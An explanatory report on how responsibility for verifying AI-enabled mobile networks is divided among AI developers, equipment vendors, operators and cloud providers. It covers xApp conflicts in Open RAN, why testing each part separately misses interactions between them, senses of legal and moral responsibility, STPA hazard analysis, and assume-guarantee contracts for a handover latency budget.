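# Who verifies an AI-enabled network: dividing responsibility among AI developers, equipment vendors and operators

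## Who builds, supplies and runs an AI-enabled network, and what is there to verify?

An AI-enabled network is a communications network in which machine-learning models help run the equipment. In a mobile phone network, these models forecast traffic, look for faults and, in some places, decide which base station should serve a phone or how an antenna should point. No single company makes the whole network. One firm trains the model, another sells the radio equipment, a third runs the service and bills the customer, and cloud and power companies supply computing and electricity. Verifying the whole network means checking, with evidence, that the assembled system meets stated requirements. Each firm can test its own part, but it is much less clear who is responsible for verifying the whole.

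The *AI-Native Networks White Paper*, published in May 2026 by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), covers networks designed so that AI routinely makes or updates control decisions during operation. It says that no party can verify such a network alone, and asks "who should bear what responsibilities, and in what forum" for verifying it. The paper is a discussion document and has no force as a standard or a rule.

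### The parties

A phone on a moving train exchanges radio signals with one base station after another. The base stations and the software that controls them make up the radio access network (RAN). The RAN connects to the core network, which manages the subscriber's connection and carries the traffic onward. Suppose the operator adds a program that uses a trained model to decide when to hand each phone from one base station to the next. Quite a few companies can now affect whether a call on that train drops.

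The AI developer designs and trains the model, and knows best what data went into it and where it becomes less accurate. An AI platform provider supplies the software environment in which the model runs and keeps the record of its versions. The equipment vendor makes and sells the base stations and the network software that carry out the model's decisions. The operator buys all this, sets the policies, holds the live traffic data and decides when the model goes live. Much of the computing may happen in a cloud company's data centre. Power companies are also involved because, as NICT points out, limits on power and cooling at peak times can prevent some processing from running. Phone makers are involved because handsets have their own limits on speed and processing. Test-equipment makers sell instruments and simulators that imitate phones, traffic or base stations for the others to test against.

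NICT's list of parties includes AI developers, power utilities, users and public institutions, but has no separate entry for network-equipment vendors or test-equipment makers. This omission is strange for a mobile network, where the vendor's products carry out the AI's decisions. The list sorts parties by function, so a vendor could appear under another name, and NICT notes that one organisation may hold several roles.

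Verizon and Ericsson, for example, each have more than one role. Verizon, an American operator, is installing a radio-network controller from Ericsson, a Swedish vendor, across the United States, and TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that both companies are writing the control programs for it. Verizon is therefore an operator and, for its own programs, an AI developer. Ericsson is a vendor, a platform provider and an AI developer. When something goes wrong, knowing which company failed is not enough to establish which role it failed in.

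Many organisations can also share a single role. A machine-learning component typically draws on open-source libraries, simulation tools, cloud services and training data that several bodies may have collected (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024, *What's my role?*). "The AI developer" is often shorthand for the firm at the end of the supply chain.

### Where the AI sits, and whether it advises or acts

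In the radio network, the main opening for outside AI is the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform on which third-party programs can control base stations. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes its two versions by their speed. The near-real-time version runs programs called xApps in control loops shorter than a second. A control loop is a repeated cycle of observing the network, deciding, acting and observing the result. The non-real-time version runs rApps, which work more slowly and mostly set policy. A third party can use these programs to change how the network allocates radio capacity, shapes its antenna beams and hands phones over between cells.

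The core network uses a different kind of AI, the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). It supplies other parts of the core with analyses, such as predictions of where phones will move or warnings of abnormal traffic. The response to a warning depends on the function that receives it, and NICT observes that this differs between deployments.

A third place is the operations centre, where staff deal with alarms and repairs. Operators are introducing agents there, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Ameur and colleagues divide automated fault handling into detecting the anomaly, finding its root cause and resolving it. They trace the recent interest in language-model agents to the last stage, which requires planning.

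Verification depends more on what happens to the AI's output than on where the AI sits. NICT distinguishes AI whose output the network executes immediately from AI that makes recommendations to a person, who makes the final decision. It adds a mixed case in which the outputs of several AI systems interact and no single output is the decision. When AI only makes recommendations, verification includes checking whether the engineer has the time and information to reject a bad one. When the network executes the output immediately, a bad decision reaches users before anyone has reviewed it, and a loop of a few milliseconds is too fast for human review. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange describes a gradual transition in which AI first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries, and eventually coordinates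 operations across different parts of the network.

### How far operators had gone by late 2026

In May 2026 NICT judged that many of these systems were still doing analysis, prediction and supplementary optimisation, and were not yet generating decisions for immediate execution. That was a fair description of the typical system, but some operators had gone further by the autumn.

T-Mobile is the clearest American case. *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company's AI changed network capacity automatically more than 11,000 times in 12 cities during the summer's football World Cup. The company also lets AI re-aim antennas when a neighbouring site fails. In Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, T-Mobile's technology chief said that during a January storm the self-organising network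 restored coverage to about two-thirds of customers after an hour and nine in ten after eight hours. However, self-organising networks date from the 4G era and engineers have been adding machine learning to them since, so some of what operators now present as AI that acts is older automation with a machine-learning component.

AT&T uses AI to read trouble tickets, suggest fixes and, in some cases, carry out the repair. But its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that handing over entire networks was still "years away", because complex problems need people. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes agents that analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and presents carrying out those actions without human intervention as the longer-term ambition. The Saudi operator STC has set 2030 as its date for autonomous operations, according to TelecomTV's *The week in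 AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026).

A "Level 4" autonomy rating applies to particular tasks rather than a whole network. The industry association TM Forum assesses operators against a scale of autonomy levels, and SNS JU's *AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from an EU research partnership, describes Level 4 as a network that analyses and decides with no human intervention. Malaysia's 5G operator DNB and Ericsson have obtained Level 4 recognition for repairing radio faults. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that the recognition covers three of five fault categories, which by DNB's count make up 98 per cent of daily incidents, and that the system still works under human supervision. It would therefore be wrong to call DNB a Level 4 network, though in October 2026 it was one of only six operators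 in the world with two such partial recognitions. By the end of 2026, AI was carrying out bounded tasks on live networks, but the evidence does not show that any large operator had given it control of a whole network.

### Verification and its neighbours

TM Forum calls its recognition "validation", a word engineers more often use for something else. The terms for checking AI are unsettled well beyond telecommunications. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft framework for evaluating AI systems and asked reviewers to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The consultation ran to 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

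The differences are easiest to see in a single example, an AI program that saves electricity by putting lightly used cells to sleep at night. A cell is the area that one base-station antenna serves. The figures below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking, with evidence, that a system meets stated requirements | The operator requires a sleeping cell to wake within 30 seconds when its neighbour fills up. Engineers overload the neighbour a thousand times and time the result. |
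| Validation | Checking that a system serves the need for which people want it | Every cell wakes on time, but engineers find that night staff at a hospital still lose calls. Thirty seconds was the wrong requirement. |
| Evaluation | Measuring how well a system performs, with or without a pass mark | The developer runs the program on a month of recorded traffic and reports a 12 per cent saving in electricity. |
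| Conformance testing | Checking that a product follows a published specification | A laboratory confirms that the program's messages to the controller have the format and order that the interface standard lays down. |
| Assurance | Justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, and the work of producing it | The operator collects these results, adds a tested way of falling back to fixed rules, and argues that the program is fit to run in one city. |

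A program can pass its conformance test and still be bad, since a correctly formatted message may carry a bad instruction. Good evaluation results don't rule out problems either. AT&T and Verizon have reported gains in throughput, coverage and spectrum efficiency from AI features in their radio networks (Tomás, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*, 2026). Such gains are averages over many users and hours, and a feature can raise the average while breaking a limit that matters to a few people, such as the hospital's night staff.

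Verification also depends on a written requirement, which is hard to produce for learned components. Ryan and colleagues give the example of a system that must recognise road signs in typical weather and light. Nobody can list every scene it will meet, so nobody can fully specify or test what it should do. The same problem applies to a requirement to "hand the phone over at the right moment". In the train example, the AI developer can still set an error limit for the model's predictions of signal strength and check it. The program's supplier can check that commands go out in time, and the vendor can check that the base station carries them out. Keeping calls connected throughout the journey is a requirement on the whole network, and only the operator deals with the passengers who would notice a dropped call.

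### Four senses of "responsible"

Saying that a company is responsible for a network's behaviour can mean several things, and people often switch between these meanings in disputes about AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), by engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, distinguishes four senses in which an actor can be responsible for an occurrence, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

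Role responsibility means having a task or duty, in this case the task of checking. The York group wants such a task to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the actor's means and compatible with the actor's other duties. If an operator's engineer has to verify a model that its developer will not let her examine, her task is not achievable.

An actor is causally responsible for a harm if it helped to bring it about. The group sets a low threshold, counting an actor as a cause if something it did or failed to do was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The actor need not be the main cause, and there are usually several causes.

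Moral responsibility means having to answer for an outcome. An actor that helped cause an outcome must justify it if the actor could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. The actor deserves blame if it also failed in a duty or took less care than others could expect.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In common-law negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. A contract claim requires a breach of the contract's terms, and with rare exceptions only the parties to the contract can bring one.

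An AI system can have a task and can cause an outcome, but Porter and colleagues exclude it from moral and legal responsibility. An inquiry that finds the AI caused a failure therefore still has to establish which people or organisations are responsible.

A different party can be responsible in each of the four senses. Suppose an operator buys the cell-sleeping program through an equipment vendor's platform and hires a test laboratory to check that it works alongside the handover program. The laboratory skips the night-time tests. One evening the AI developer's model mispredicts the traffic after a concert and puts three cells to sleep, and several thousand people lose service for an hour. The laboratory had the task of checking. The developer's model caused the outage, in the everyday sense. The operator has to answer to its customers because it chose to switch the program on. The vendor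 pays because its contract with the operator guaranteed coverage for any program on its platform, whoever wrote it.

This split is less clean than it looks, because the York conditions set such a low threshold for causation that the laboratory's omission and the operator's decision to go live were causes too. The operator would not be morally answerable unless its decision was a cause, and Porter and colleagues also list causation among the necessary conditions of liability. However, Ryan and colleagues note that a party can be vicariously responsible in law without any causal contribution, as an employer may be for an employee. A party that is mainly responsible in one sense will therefore often be partly responsible in another.

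The party with a duty to check is not necessarily the one that pays damages, either. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says model developers should document limitations and versions, hardware makers should deal with mechanical and electrical hazards, and integrators should validate interfaces. It adds that these duties support accountability but do not determine legal liability. Liability may instead fall on the party against whom a claim is easiest to prove. Porter and colleagues analyse a hypothetical collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, after the radio link to the crewless ship's remote operator fails and salt-covered cameras cause its collision-avoidance AI to fail. Six parties in this example have legal duties, including the communications provider. Tracing the AI's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated,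 so a claimant may prefer to sue whoever made or maintained the cameras.

In 2018 an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept reclassifying her and lost the information about her path each time, so the warning to the safety driver, who was distracted, came late. Ryan and colleagues reviewed the official findings and marked Uber as a causal contributor in four of them: weak monitoring of the driver, inadequate risk analysis, the deactivation of the automatic braking system and a poor safety culture. They also marked the lack of government oversight as a contributing cause. Prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court, so no court ruled on its share of the responsibility. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The York group uses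 the term "liability sink" for a person in that position, who absorbs the legal consequences of a system that others designed. A network engineer who approves an AI agent's repair plans on a night shift is in a similar position.

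## Why does testing every part not verify the whole?

A network can malfunction even when every company in the chain has thoroughly tested its own part and every part has passed. The parts share base stations, radio capacity and computers, and each part changes the conditions under which the others work. Engineers knew this long before they put machine learning into networks. NICT argues that spreading AI control across several companies worsens the problem so much that the usual way of testing no longer works.

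### Three premises of conventional testing

According to NICT, conventional network testing rests on three premises: testers can isolate what they are testing, reproduce a result under fixed conditions, and trace an outcome to the decision that caused it. An ordinary router satisfies all three. It chooses paths by fixed rules, so a tester can send known traffic through it and compare its choices with its configuration file. If it picks the wrong path, the tester can find the cause in the file and the routing table.

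In an AI-controlled network, a router may switch paths because one company's AI predicted a surge in traffic, another company's AI found that its computers were overloaded, and a third system combined these results and sent the instruction. The router forwards traffic exactly as its specification requires, so testing it doesn't show whether the new path was a good choice.

Testing a model outside the network removes much of what determines its behaviour. The model's decisions change the network, and the changed network supplies its next input, mixed with the effects of whatever other companies' systems did in the meantime. A model that keeps learning also has a different internal state on each run, so identical traffic can produce different decisions. The reasons for an outcome are spread across several companies' logs, which differ in format and detail.

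NICT's main example is an edge node, a small computing site close to the base stations. Traffic surges, and the operator's AI adjusts bandwidth at the edge. At the same time, a cloud company's AI detects a power shortage at its main cluster and moves customers' AI work out to the edge. Each decision is sensible given what that company's system can observe, but the combined load overloads the node. The operator's tests would not have caught this because they did not include the cloud company.

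The two companies could agree on a limit to how much work the cloud company may move. NICT accepts that such agreements can set constraints, but argues that a static agreement cannot cover every situation when the decision logic on both sides keeps changing. That seems too pessimistic for this example. A fixed limit would protect the node whatever either AI had learned, although it would leave capacity idle on quiet days.

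### Two cells that never settle

In a smaller example with invented numbers, two neighbouring cells have equal capacity. Cell A carries a load of 60 per cent and cell B carries 30 per cent. One company's energy saver may put a cell to sleep if its load is below 35 per cent and the neighbour that takes over its users would stay under 95 per cent. Another company's load balancer wakes a sleeping cell when its neighbour's load passes 80 per cent.

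1. Cell B is at 30 per cent, and moving its users would bring cell A to 90 per cent. Both figures are within the energy saver's limits, so it shuts B down.
2. Cell A is now at 90 per cent, which is above 80, so the load balancer wakes B.
3. The users spread out again, A returns to 60 per cent and B to 30, and the energy saver shuts B down once more.

Both programs passed their tests. The energy saver's developer confirmed that it shut down only lightly used cells and never pushed a neighbouring cell past 95 per cent. The load balancer's developer tested it with a busy cell beside a sleeping one and confirmed that it woke the sleeping cell and relieved the busy one. Neither test included a second program that could undo the result. On the live network, B's users have to change cells twice in every cycle, and each change risks dropping a call.

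Testing the two programs together might not reveal the fault either, because with B below 35 per cent, the loop occurs only when the combined load is between 80 and 95 per cent. At 70 per cent B goes to sleep and stays asleep, and at 100 per cent it never goes to sleep. A waiting period after each switch would slow the loop but not end it, because the loads would be the same when the period ended. The fix is to bring the energy saver's limit of 95 per cent below the load balancer's limit of 80 per cent. Either company could make such a change in minutes if it knew the other's limit.

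Real designs guard against this behaviour. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (Kryszkiewicz, Kułacz and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast program that switches off a cell when its load falls below one threshold and switches it back on when its neighbours' average load passes another. After any switch, the program doesn't switch that cell or its neighbours for a fixed period. A slower companion program monitors for repeated switching and adjusts the thresholds. In a simulation of 60 cells, based on the layout and traffic of a Deutsche Telekom network, one setting cut power use by about 28 per cent, but the share of users who got less speed than they requested rose from 9.3 to 13.1 per cent.

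The two programs work together because one team designed both. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues expect such pairs to come from a single vendor, since current standards give programs no way to interpret each other's goals. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) describes a similar restriction, in which only one program may switch cells on or off, about once every nine minutes. Both designs gain stability by limiting the freedom to combine programs from different companies, which was a main reason for opening the network to outside programs.

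### Conflicts between xApps

The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body that writes the specifications for the RIC, sorts clashes between xApps into direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. In a direct conflict, two xApps set the same parameter to different values. The two-cell loop is a direct conflict because both xApps control whether cell B is on.

In an indirect conflict, xApps control different parameters that affect the same result. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives the example of an xApp that tilts an antenna to improve coverage. The tilt causes more dropped calls, which a second xApp is trying to prevent by managing handovers.

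An implicit conflict arises from a dependency that is not visible beforehand. In Wadud and colleagues' example, a load balancer steers users towards neighbouring cells while an energy saver lowers the power of those cells. The users get a weak signal, and many handovers fail.

Researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in different ways, and Wadud and colleagues criticize the official definitions as unclear. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) reserves "implicit" for xApps that pursue different performance measures and accidentally harm each other. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for conflicts in which the dependency between parameters cannot be observed. Under the second definition, a conflict stops being implicit once someone has found and measured it, so nobody can write a test for a specific implicit conflict in advance.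 Testers can still check limits on the whole network, such as its total transmit power, without knowing which combination of programs might break them.

### What the experiments measured

*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a direct conflict between two xApps, run in a Virginia Tech laboratory with real phones and over-the-air signals. The researchers divided one base station's capacity into two slices, shares reserved for different groups of users. One xApp gave the priority slice more capacity as more phones joined it. The other always divided capacity equally. Both sent new instructions every ten seconds.

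With one phone on each slice, both formulas gave each slice half, and the network was stable. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first formula gave that slice about 58 per cent while the second still gave it 50, and download speeds began to swing. A joint test with only two phones would therefore have missed the problem. The standard deviation of the speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs. It fell to 0.65 in ten further runs in which the controller rejected the second xApp's instructions whenever they clashed with the first's. A test of average speed alone could also easily have missed the problem, because the mean differed far less, at 14.2 megabits per second without the conflict control and 15.1 with it.

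The *PACIFISTA* experiments found a larger loss on Colosseum, a laboratory system that connects real radios through emulated radio conditions. An xApp for maximising throughput delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second when it ran alone. An energy-saving xApp, also running alone, limited the network to about 5 of its 50 resource blocks, the units in which a base station allocates capacity. When the two ran together, both missed their goals, as throughput was about half of what the first had achieved alone and the network used more blocks than it had under the second alone.

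Could the companies have predicted this from their separate tests? Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, proved that in general they could not, however much data they collected. They describe the next state of a network under programs A and B as a sum:

next state = baseline + effect of A + effect of B + joint effect of A and B + noise

The joint effect is, by definition, zero whenever either program is at its default setting, and a separate test always keeps one program at its default. Two networks that differ only in the joint effect therefore produce identical test records, and more separate testing cannot distinguish them.

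The proof concerns what data alone can reveal, and knowledge of how the network works can fill some of the gap. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a base station obeys the latest instruction it received. If an energy saver sends instructions every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10, the energy saver should determine the setting about five-sixths of the time. They recorded each xApp separately, mixed the two records in those proportions to make a prediction, and compared it with joint runs on Colosseum. The tests used one base station, three phones and three combinations of timing.

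The predictions were good for throughput, where the largest gap between the predicted and measured cumulative distributions was between 0.08 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the allocation of resource blocks, the gap reached 0.45 in one combination. The method assumes that each xApp behaves much the same alongside others as it does alone, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when the programs react strongly to each other. The programs in the two-cell example react this way. A load balancer tested on a network where nothing puts cells to sleep never sends a wake instruction, so the record of testing it alone would not include the behaviour that causes the loop.

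Separate records can also help testers decide where to look. Fang and colleagues trained a model on such records and used it to search for starting conditions likely to cause a conflict, then ran both xApps together in a simulator to check. In a small simulated network with three base stations and five phones, between 93 and 100 per cent of the ten top-ranked conditions produced a real conflict, depending on the type of conflict, compared with 8 to 15 per cent of randomly sampled conditions. The researchers had tuned the definition of a conflict to make conflicts rare, so the figure for random sampling does not show how often xApps conflict on live networks. Confirming each conflict still required running the xApps together, and someone had to define a conflict beforehand.

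### When customers' AI takes the computing power

Programs can interfere with each other even when they don't change the same network settings. NICT describes an operator that runs an xApp and customers' AI services, such as video analysis, on the same server near a base station. When customers send more work, the queue for the processors grows and the xApp's instructions arrive late. The xApp has not changed, and its decisions may be correct for the network as it was a moment earlier.

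*Eunoia* (2026) reports a laboratory measurement of a closely related case, in which the software that processes radio signals competed with customer AI. The researchers ran a 5G network with four emulated phones on a single Nvidia server, and ran a language model for controlling robots on the same graphics processor. When nothing managed how the two shared the processor, the language model occupied most of it. The radio software missed its 3-millisecond deadline for handling incoming signals, errors multiplied, and the radio network stalled after 120 seconds. Both workloads ran stably when the researchers added a program that monitored the radio software and reserved enough of the processor for it.

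*Weaver* (2026) puts the time needed to reallocate the processor at about 0.3 seconds with one common method and 7 seconds with another, while radio processing has deadlines of a millisecond or less. An operator using either method therefore has to reserve capacity before a surge. A large reserve wastes expensive hardware, and a small one risks the kind of stall seen in the laboratory.

This also limits what a vendor can show with its own benchmark. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) argues for testing the complete cell site with its real number of antennas, expected traffic and the customers' AI running alongside. It also argues for reporting missed deadlines and the slowest responses as well as throughput. A vendor can run such a test only if it knows what else the operator plans to run on the server.

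### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

Much of this evidence involves no machine learning. The two xApps at Virginia Tech applied fixed formulas, and the opposed xApps in *PACIFISTA* drew their settings at random around fixed averages. Kryszkiewicz and colleagues avoided sophisticated AI to keep their programs explainable, but still had to guard against endless switching. By contrast, three xApps in *PACIFISTA* that had learned by trial and error, all with the same goals, generally received low conflict scores. Conflict seems to depend more on opposing goals and shared resources than on whether a program learned its behaviour.

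NICT reports that even before AI spread through networks, staff sometimes found that every part was working as designed while the network as a whole seemed wrong. The assumption that testers can isolate a part was therefore never quite true, and it fails wherever several automatic controllers share a network.

AI makes the conflicts harder to find. Anyone with both manuals could find the two-cell loop by comparing the two thresholds, 95 and 80. A neural network contains no such thresholds, so testers have to run it and search for bad combinations of inputs. There are too many possible inputs to test them all.

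Agents built on language models complicate testing further because they work from each other's plans and text. Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, tried 486 configurations of five agents that plan, coordinate, allocate resources, write code and check the result. They varied the agents' "personas", instructions that set an agent's priorities and its attitude to risk. Changing one agent's persona altered the results of all five and moved the overall score by between −0.74 and +6.21 per cent. These effects are modest, and the scores measure the agents' plans and code rather than a live network. Even so, if one company changed its agent's instructions, retesting that agent alone would not be enough.

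Tests stop being repeatable mainly when a model learns during operation. If the model is frozen, an engineer who replays recorded inputs through the same version, with the same software and random settings, should get the same decision. NICT says that methods which update at runtime make complete prior verification "fundamentally difficult", whereas for pre-trained models and fixed rules it attributes the difficulty to the variety of inputs. Its broader claim that testers cannot reproduce identical conditions is therefore too strong for frozen models.

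Replaying yesterday's loads through the energy saver would show why it shut down cell B, but it wouldn't show how the load balancer responded unless someone ran that program too. With a model that learns in service, replay can't reliably explain even the shutdown unless someone saved the model's state at the time. A frozen model's test results can also go out of date. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) point out in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that changes elsewhere in the network can invalidate the assumptions under which engineers accepted a decision, and another company's update is one such change.

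Divided ownership causes different difficulties, which would remain even if every model were frozen. A single company that owned all the programs would still have many combinations to test, since twenty xApps form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might clash only at certain loads. But that company could run the most worrying combinations together, inspect the programs involved and read one set of logs. Separate companies often cannot do this. Fang and colleagues note that vendors rarely test their xApps together, and Wadud and colleagues note that most xApps are not open source, which makes realistic joint simulations hard to build.

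Some conflicts also have no right answer until someone ranks the goals. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated an energy-saving xApp that requested lower transmit power and a coverage xApp that requested higher power in the same cell. The best compromise depended on network conditions and the weight the operator gave to saving energy. The operator can choose that weight and the vendors can't, but the operator may be unable to look inside either xApp to check how it will respond.

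## How can each party's evidence be combined into a claim about the whole?

### Drawing the boundary

Whoever makes a claim about the whole network has to state which parts it covers, which operating conditions it applies to, and which harms it rules out, because "the network works" is too vague to verify.

For the handover program on the train, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a call stays connected only if the network acts within 100 milliseconds of measuring the phone's signal. A base station measures the signal and reports it. A model on a cloud company's server chooses the next cell. The operator's transport network, the cables and switches between sites, carries the instruction back, and the vendor's base station executes it. A usable claim would be that at least 99.6 per cent of handover instructions take effect within 100 milliseconds along this railway line, with up to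 300 phones in a cell and trains at up to 200 kilometres an hour.

That claim covers only calls lost because a handover came late. The operator needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, for harm caused by a handover that happened on time but went to the wrong cell.

The boundary also determines who has to supply evidence. If it includes the server, the cloud company must show that the model gets enough computing power. If it excludes the server, sufficient computing power becomes an operating condition, and the claim doesn't apply when the server runs short. Narrowing the boundary makes the claim easier to prove, but it doesn't make calls any safer.

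DNV, a Norwegian company that sells assurance services, distinguishes four levels in its position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance. In the train example, these are the model, the 100-millisecond loop, the trains and other customers' workloads, and the rules on who may approve a new version of the model. DNV argues that risks also come from interactions between levels. A change in governance, such as letting the developer update the model overnight, can therefore undermine evidence about the loop.

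### From hazards to requirements for each party

Once the parties agree on a boundary, they need to work out what each must guarantee. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) quotes an observation from systems engineering that almost all integration failures occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. A list of ways each part might break would miss many of these problems.

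System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead from how a system is controlled. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They draw the whole control structure, showing which people and machines instruct which others and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then look for the causes and turn each one into a requirement.

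For the instruction "move this phone to cell B", the analysis might produce these results:

| Unsafe instruction | Possible cause | Requirement | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None comes as the train leaves the cell | A measurement report went missing | Detect missing reports and send them again | Equipment vendor |
| It names a cell that is asleep | The model's list of active cells is out of date | Tell the model before a cell goes to sleep | Operator |
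| It takes effect after 100 milliseconds | Another customer's work occupies the processor | Reserve half the processor for the model | Cloud company |
| It sends the phone back and forth | The model reacts to brief dips in signal | Wait before returning a phone to its last cell | AI developer |

The third row gives a requirement to a company that has no part in radio engineering and might never have appeared in a test plan for the model. However, STPA does not show that anyone meets the requirements, and the analysts can only examine instructions and feedback they know about. If nobody tells them that the server has other customers, they will leave out the third row.

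### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

Each requirement depends on conditions. For example, the AI developer can promise a fast answer only if the model has enough processing capacity. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) expresses such conditional promises mathematically, for industries such as car and aircraft manufacturing, where one company assembles parts from many suppliers.

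A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the assumption, meaning the set of behaviours that the part's surroundings may show, and G is the guarantee. A behaviour is a complete record of one possible run, with every input and output over time. A part M, which is the set of behaviours it can produce, meets the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A part meets its contract if every behaviour that satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the guarantee G. For the handover model, A could be "the model has at least half of the graphics processor" and G "the model answers within 40 milliseconds". The part may do anything when the assumption fails, so a model that crashes whenever it has less than half of the processor still meets this contract.

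Contracts are easier to combine in saturated form, which means replacing G with "G, or else A failed". The developer's guarantee becomes "the answer comes within 40 milliseconds, or the model had less than half the processor". Exactly the same models meet the contract before and after this change. For two saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂), Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone define the combined contract (A, G) as

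G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The first line means that both promises hold for the combined parts. The second starts from the requirement that the surroundings satisfy both assumptions, then relaxes it by adding every behaviour in which at least one promise fails (¬ means "not"). This is safe because parts that meet their contracts never produce those behaviours. As a result, one part's assumption drops out of the combined contract if the other part already guarantees it.

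Suppose the cloud company guarantees the model half the processor, assuming its site has full electrical power. Combining the two contracts removes the assumption about the processor and leaves only the one about electricity. Benveniste and colleagues proved that if each part meets its own contract, the two together meet the combined contract. The operator can therefore rely on the combined contract without examining the model or the cloud company's scheduling software, as long as both companies have shown that they meet their own contracts.

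The same mathematics helps determine whether a new part can replace an old one, and what to require from a supplier when the rest of the system is already fixed. A new part can replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so a new version of the model that answers in 35 milliseconds with 40 per cent of the processor is a safe substitute as far as this contract goes. For supplier requirements, Incer and colleagues describe an operation called the quotient, which calculates the loosest contract that a missing part could meet while still allowing the whole to meet its specification. If the other three stages of the handover loop take up to 50 milliseconds, the model may take up to 50.

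*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) presents contracts as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between companies in a supply chain. According to the paper, costly rework between companies often happens because a supplier receives an incomplete description of the conditions in which its part will operate, including possible interference through shared resources. The paper also cites a 2008 survey in which 63 per cent of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late. The survey is old and doesn't show that contracts would have prevented the delays.

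### A 100-millisecond loop

The contracts for the handover loop might look like this:

| Stage | Party | Guarantee | Assumption | Who must make the assumption true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio measurement and report | Equipment vendor | 20 ms | At most 300 phones in the cell | Operator |
| Inference (the model's answer) | AI developer | 40 ms | At least half the processor | Cloud company |
| Transport | Operator | 15 ms | Links less than 70 per cent full | Operator |
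| Execution | Equipment vendor | 15 ms | No other instruction in progress for the phone | Operator |

The four guarantees add up to 90 milliseconds, which leaves 10 to spare.

No company can promise that its stage will always be on time. Suppose each keeps its guarantee 99.9 per cent of the time when its assumption holds. The chance that at least one of the four fails is then at most 4 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.4 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.3994 per cent. If a busy evening tends to slow all four stages at once, it is lower because the failures overlap.

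A figure of 0.4 per cent may still be too high. At that rate, a loop that makes ten decisions a second could be late once every 25 seconds on average. The parties also have to agree on the period over which they measure "99.9 per cent of the time". If they measure over a 30-day month, a stage could fail for 43 minutes straight during one evening rush hour and still meet the target.

The calculation also depends on every assumption being true. If some assumption fails 1 per cent of the time, the limit on late decisions rises from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, and the four companies' test results do not show most of that risk.

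Now another customer of the cloud company starts a large video-analysis job on the same server. The handover model's share of the processor falls from a half to a third, so its answers take 60 milliseconds. The loop takes up to 110 milliseconds, and a large fraction of handovers may come too late while the job runs.

The AI developer did not break its contract, even though the timings show that its stage is the slow one. It promised 40 milliseconds only if the model had half the processor, and the model had less. The cloud company had guaranteed that share, so it broke its contract unless its own assumption about electrical power had also failed. If nobody had guaranteed the share, it would have remained an assumption of the combined contract, and the operator would have had to make it true before claiming that the loop met its deadline.

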